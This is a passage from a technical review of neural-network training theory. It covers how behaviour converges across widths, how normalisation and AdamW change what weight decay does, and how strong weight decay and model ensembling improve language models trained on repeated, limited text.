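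Computing the infinite-width limit exactly is impractical for large architectures. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov et al., 2023) instead trains networks of increasing width and checks whether their behaviour converges. It uses ResNets for images and transformers for text, and mostly shows each example only once.

| Data | Width at which loss curves nearly agree | Training |
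|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | about 512 | Four passes with heavily altered copies |
| Wikitext-103, Wikipedia articles | about 4,000 | One pass |

These widths are realistic, since GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288. Besides agreeing in average loss, wide networks scored the correct answer similarly on individual test examples, and their hidden features and attention patterns became alike. By contrast, *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) reports that finite networks with the fixed-kernel scaling depart from their limit after only a few steps, especially when trained with cross-entropy.

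This consistency lets engineers tune a learning rate on a narrow network and use it on a wide one. Researchers had conjectured that this works because μP has a feature-learning limit, and *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves a result of this kind.

On ImageNet and text, narrow networks follow wide ones at first and then gradually fall behind, and the width needed for agreement grows with training time. Part of the difference comes from the random starting weights. This part shrinks in proportion to 1/width, and averaging several networks can remove it. But Vyas and colleagues found that a group of narrow networks still performed worse than a single wide one, a systematic difference they call the bias of narrower width.

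Training repeatedly on the same data makes the differences between widths larger. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks for many passes over 200,000 images, test performance converged across widths, but training loss still differed even among the widest networks they tried. When they replaced half of the labels in a set of 50,000 images with noise, the networks clearly overfitted. In such cases a wider network may no longer be better than a narrower one.

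Vyas and colleagues used their widest network as a stand-in for the infinite one, so their results show that the networks approach each other, but not that they approach a calculated limit. The feature-learning limit has no general formula for its penalty, so its success supports the idea that width stops mattering but doesn't identify the function the network will learn.

### What normalisation does to weight decay

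The representation cost gives an explicit penalty, but it assumes that weight decay penalises functions. In most modern networks, normalisation layers interfere with this. They rescale the values passing through them to a standard size, so if one follows a layer with weights W, replacing W by cW for any positive c leaves the function unchanged. For example, weights one hundredth as large give the same function with one ten-thousandth of the penalty. The penalty from this layer can therefore be made arbitrarily close to zero without changing the function.

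Weight decay still affects such a layer, but by changing how fast it learns. Since the length of W doesn't matter, only its direction does. A step of length ηu, where η is the learning rate, turns a vector of length |W| through an angle of about ηu/|W|, so shorter weights turn faster. Suppose every step is perpendicular to W. Each step then adds η²u² to |W|², while weight decay removes about 2ηλ|W|². The two balance when

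η/|W| = √(2ηλ)/u

The quantity on the left is the effective learning rate. In this balance, it depends on the learning rate and the weight decay only through their product ηλ, so doubling either one has the same effect.

The optimiser adds a second complication, because most language models are trained with AdamW. Like Adam, it divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's recent size. Adam would also rescale the gradient of a weight penalty included in the loss. AdamW avoids this with "decoupled" weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, separately from the gradient step. Training then no longer minimises the loss plus a multiple of the squared weights. In a simplified version that uses only the sign of each gradient, a weight that starts between −1/λ and 1/λ can never leave that range. With the usual λ = 0.1, the range is −10 to 10, which hardly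 restricts the weights.

### Equal penalties, different test errors

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, tested the classical view on ResNets trained for hundreds of passes over CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They trained with different learning rates, then reduced them all to the same small value. Several runs ended with the same training loss and sum of squared weights, and hence the same penalised objective, but with different test errors. The runs that had used a large learning rate had the lowest test errors.

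A tie of this kind doesn't contradict the theory of representation cost, which allows several functions to have the same penalty. But it means that the penalised objective could not tell the better networks from the worse ones. D'Angelo and colleagues propose another explanation. Each training step uses a random sample of the data, which makes the gradients noisy. Weight decay with a large learning rate keeps the training loss from falling to zero, so the noise persists. They conjecture that the average of the noisy weights behaves as if training also penalised

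η σ² × (average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights)

where σ measures the noise. As ηλ increased, this gradient became shorter in their experiments, while the test error fell and then rose again. On Tiny ImageNet, the best value of ηλ was about 0.005.

The average squared length in this formula is the tangent kernel K(x, x) averaged over the data. For networks with one hidden layer, a closely related quantity limits how much the function learned at a stable minimum can bend. The conjecture is therefore compatible with a function-space description of trained ResNets, but the penalty would depend on the learning rate and the noise as well as on weight decay.

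### Weight decay when each text appears once

D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay had no regularising effect on language models trained on each text only once. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 transformer on about 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its losses on training text and new text were almost the same even without weight decay. Weight decay still lowered the final training loss. When they removed it and adjusted the learning rate at every step to keep the effective learning rate the same, the loss followed the same curve. Adding an ordinary penalty to the loss gave the same benefit as decoupled weight decay.

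Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, measured this equivalence much more precisely. They trained pairs of models with different learning rates and weight sizes but matching effective learning rates. In each of 26 comparisons, with models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss curves differed by less than 0.005 on average. In a typical configuration, changing only the random starting weights made a difference of 0.011. A run without weight decay reproduced the curve of a run with λ = 0.1 to within 0.0048.

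The equivalence became less accurate when Liu and colleagues removed one kind of normalisation, and much less accurate when they also fixed the adjustable factors inside the remaining normalisation layers. The second change makes the network less sensitive to the size of its weights, so the argument about directions can't fully explain the equivalence. D'Angelo and colleagues also found that runs without weight decay could fail in bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in large-scale training. Two models with the same loss may still compute different functions.

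### Are language models overparameterised?

The Chinchilla rule, a common guideline for language models named after the model that popularised it, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers who want small, cheap models may use 2,000. Such a model is trained on most of its text only once and does not come close to fitting it exactly. The theory's original question, which of many exact fits training will produce, therefore does not arise.

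That may change, because text is becoming scarce relative to computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%. To simulate a future in which text is the main constraint, Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters with repeated passes over the same 200 million tokens. The largest had seven parameters per token, 140 times the ratio given by the Chinchilla rule.

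With standard settings, both too many passes and too many parameters made predictions on new text worse, and the 1.4-billion model did worse than the 600-million one. Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes together for each size. The best weight decay was between 0.8 and 3.2, up to 32 times the usual 0.1, and larger models were now consistently better. Their losses followed the curve

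loss ≈ 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. This is the average cross-entropy per token, and lowering it by 0.1 raises the typical probability of the correct next token by about a tenth. The estimated loss of an infinitely large model is 3.43. The curve has three fitted constants and rests on only four model sizes, though repeating the calculation with three sets of random seeds changed the limit by at most 0.02.

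The steady improvement agrees with theory for overparameterised regression, which predicts that larger models don't hurt when the penalty is well tuned. But it does not show that weight decay acted as a penalty. The best learning rates were lower for the two larger models, so the product ηλ varied only between 0.0024 and 0.0048, although λ varied fourfold. With the usual λ and the same learning rates, the product would be 0.0001 to 0.0003. The results are therefore also consistent with weight decay mainly setting the effective learning rate. Repeating Liu and colleagues' matching experiment with λ near 3 and many passes over the same text could distinguish between the two explanations.

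### The 2026 follow-up studies

Later experiments confirm that strong weight decay helps when text repeats. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, provide the cleanest test because they changed weight decay and kept the other settings fixed. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. In the simplest version of their formula, repetition adds

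P × (number of extra passes) × (parameters/unique tokens)

to the loss. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the coefficient P by about 70%.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on 100 million unique tokens. Raising weight decay well above its usual value and retuning the learning rate reduced the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. They also found that having too little text harms larger models more. The standard Chinchilla formula for predicting loss can't reproduce this interaction because it adds separate terms for model size and data.

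Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, measured how the best weight decay changes, searching for the best settings at 110 combinations of model size, data and number of passes. Their fitted rule is

best λ ∝ (parameters)^0.40 × (passes)^0.66 / (unique tokens)^0.87

The best weight decay λ decreases with more data, as one would expect of a penalty. Its dependence on model size is harder to reconcile with the theory. Once a network with one hidden layer is wide enough, the function-space problem no longer depends on its width, so the best λ shouldn't either. In these experiments, however, the best λ was about 74% higher for a model with four times as many parameters. Since λ also affects the effective learning rate, this is evidence against treating λ as the coefficient of a fixed penalty, but not against every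 function-space description.

The choice of λ and other settings affects the loss in practice. When Baron and colleagues followed an earlier recipe that kept these settings fixed, the best predicted loss for 100 million tokens was 3.35, and using more computation made the loss worse. Retuning the settings and averaging several models gave 3.27 with the same computation and less than 3.20 with ten times as much.

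### What ensembles reveal about the learned function

Averaging the outputs of several models also tests whether training selects a single function. If every run learned the same function, averaging would not change the outputs. Kim and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data, then averaged the models' scores for each possible next token.

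| Models trained on 200 million tokens | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, usual weight decay | 3.75 | Measured |
| One model with 300 million parameters, tuned | 3.57 | Measured |
| One infinitely large model, tuned | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Infinitely many 300-million models, same settings | 3.34 | Extrapolated |
| Infinitely many 300-million models, retuned | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
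| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

The last line matters most for the theory. If very large models all converged to one function, averaging them could not do better than the best of them, and the loss could not fall below 3.43. If the extrapolations are right, different runs still learn different functions however large the models become, so the architecture, data and weight decay would not determine the learned function even in the limit. Varying only the starting weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit of averaging.

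Kim and colleagues also trained a 300-million-parameter model on the original text and text generated by a group of eight models. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the group and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly. So a model of this size can represent a much better function than ordinary training finds.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found a similar advantage in small language models trained repeatedly on up to 100 million tokens. A single model's loss on new text was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose. Four models together had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width, using the same amount of computation. Vyas and colleagues found the opposite when each example appears only once, with one wide network beating several narrow ones. Repeating the data makes the disagreement between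 runs matter more than the narrow networks' shared bias, which is the main problem with fresh data.

Yang and colleagues explain the effect with a model whose hidden features are random and fixed. Let S be the average squared error of one network, and T the average product of the errors of two networks trained on the same data. The squared error of an average of K networks is then

T + (S − T)/K

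Averaging K networks does not remove T, the error that they share. The rest of the error falls as 1/K. Kim and colleagues' language models came close to this rate, although they use a cross-entropy loss and their features are not fixed.

The model also reproduces the rise in test error late in training, but less convincingly. When the targets contain no noise, its error grows without limit only if it has as many weights as examples. In Lovelace and colleagues' language models, however, the harm from repeating text kept growing as the number of parameters increased relative to the data.

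### Which predictions hold

The theories predict some quantities accurately. The fixed-kernel limit predicts the whole function learned by very wide networks trained with small steps, and the tangent kernel of an existing language model describes much of its fine-tuning. In the feature-learning scaling, the losses and individual outputs of a moderately wide network predict those of a wider one, most reliably early in training and on fresh data. The benefit of averaging in language models is also close to the predicted 1/K. Other descriptions replace part or all of a network with a free function. Of these, neural collapse predicts how training features are arranged in many classifiers, and the patch theory predicts individual images from purely convolutional generators.

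Other predictions are correct only about the direction of an effect. Stopping early and regularising more strongly both reduce overfitting, and good tuning lets larger models keep improving, but the theories don't give the best settings for a practical network. Similarly, the field theory of mean–variance regression gives the order of the regions but not their boundaries.

The theories do not predict the test accuracy of a pooled convolutional network, the best weight decay for a language model, or the particular function that one training run will produce. No one has tested whether large networks minimise the representation cost. The direct checks used networks with a single input, and the experiments on practical networks measured losses and weight sizes, which are poor indicators of that cost in networks with normalisation layers.
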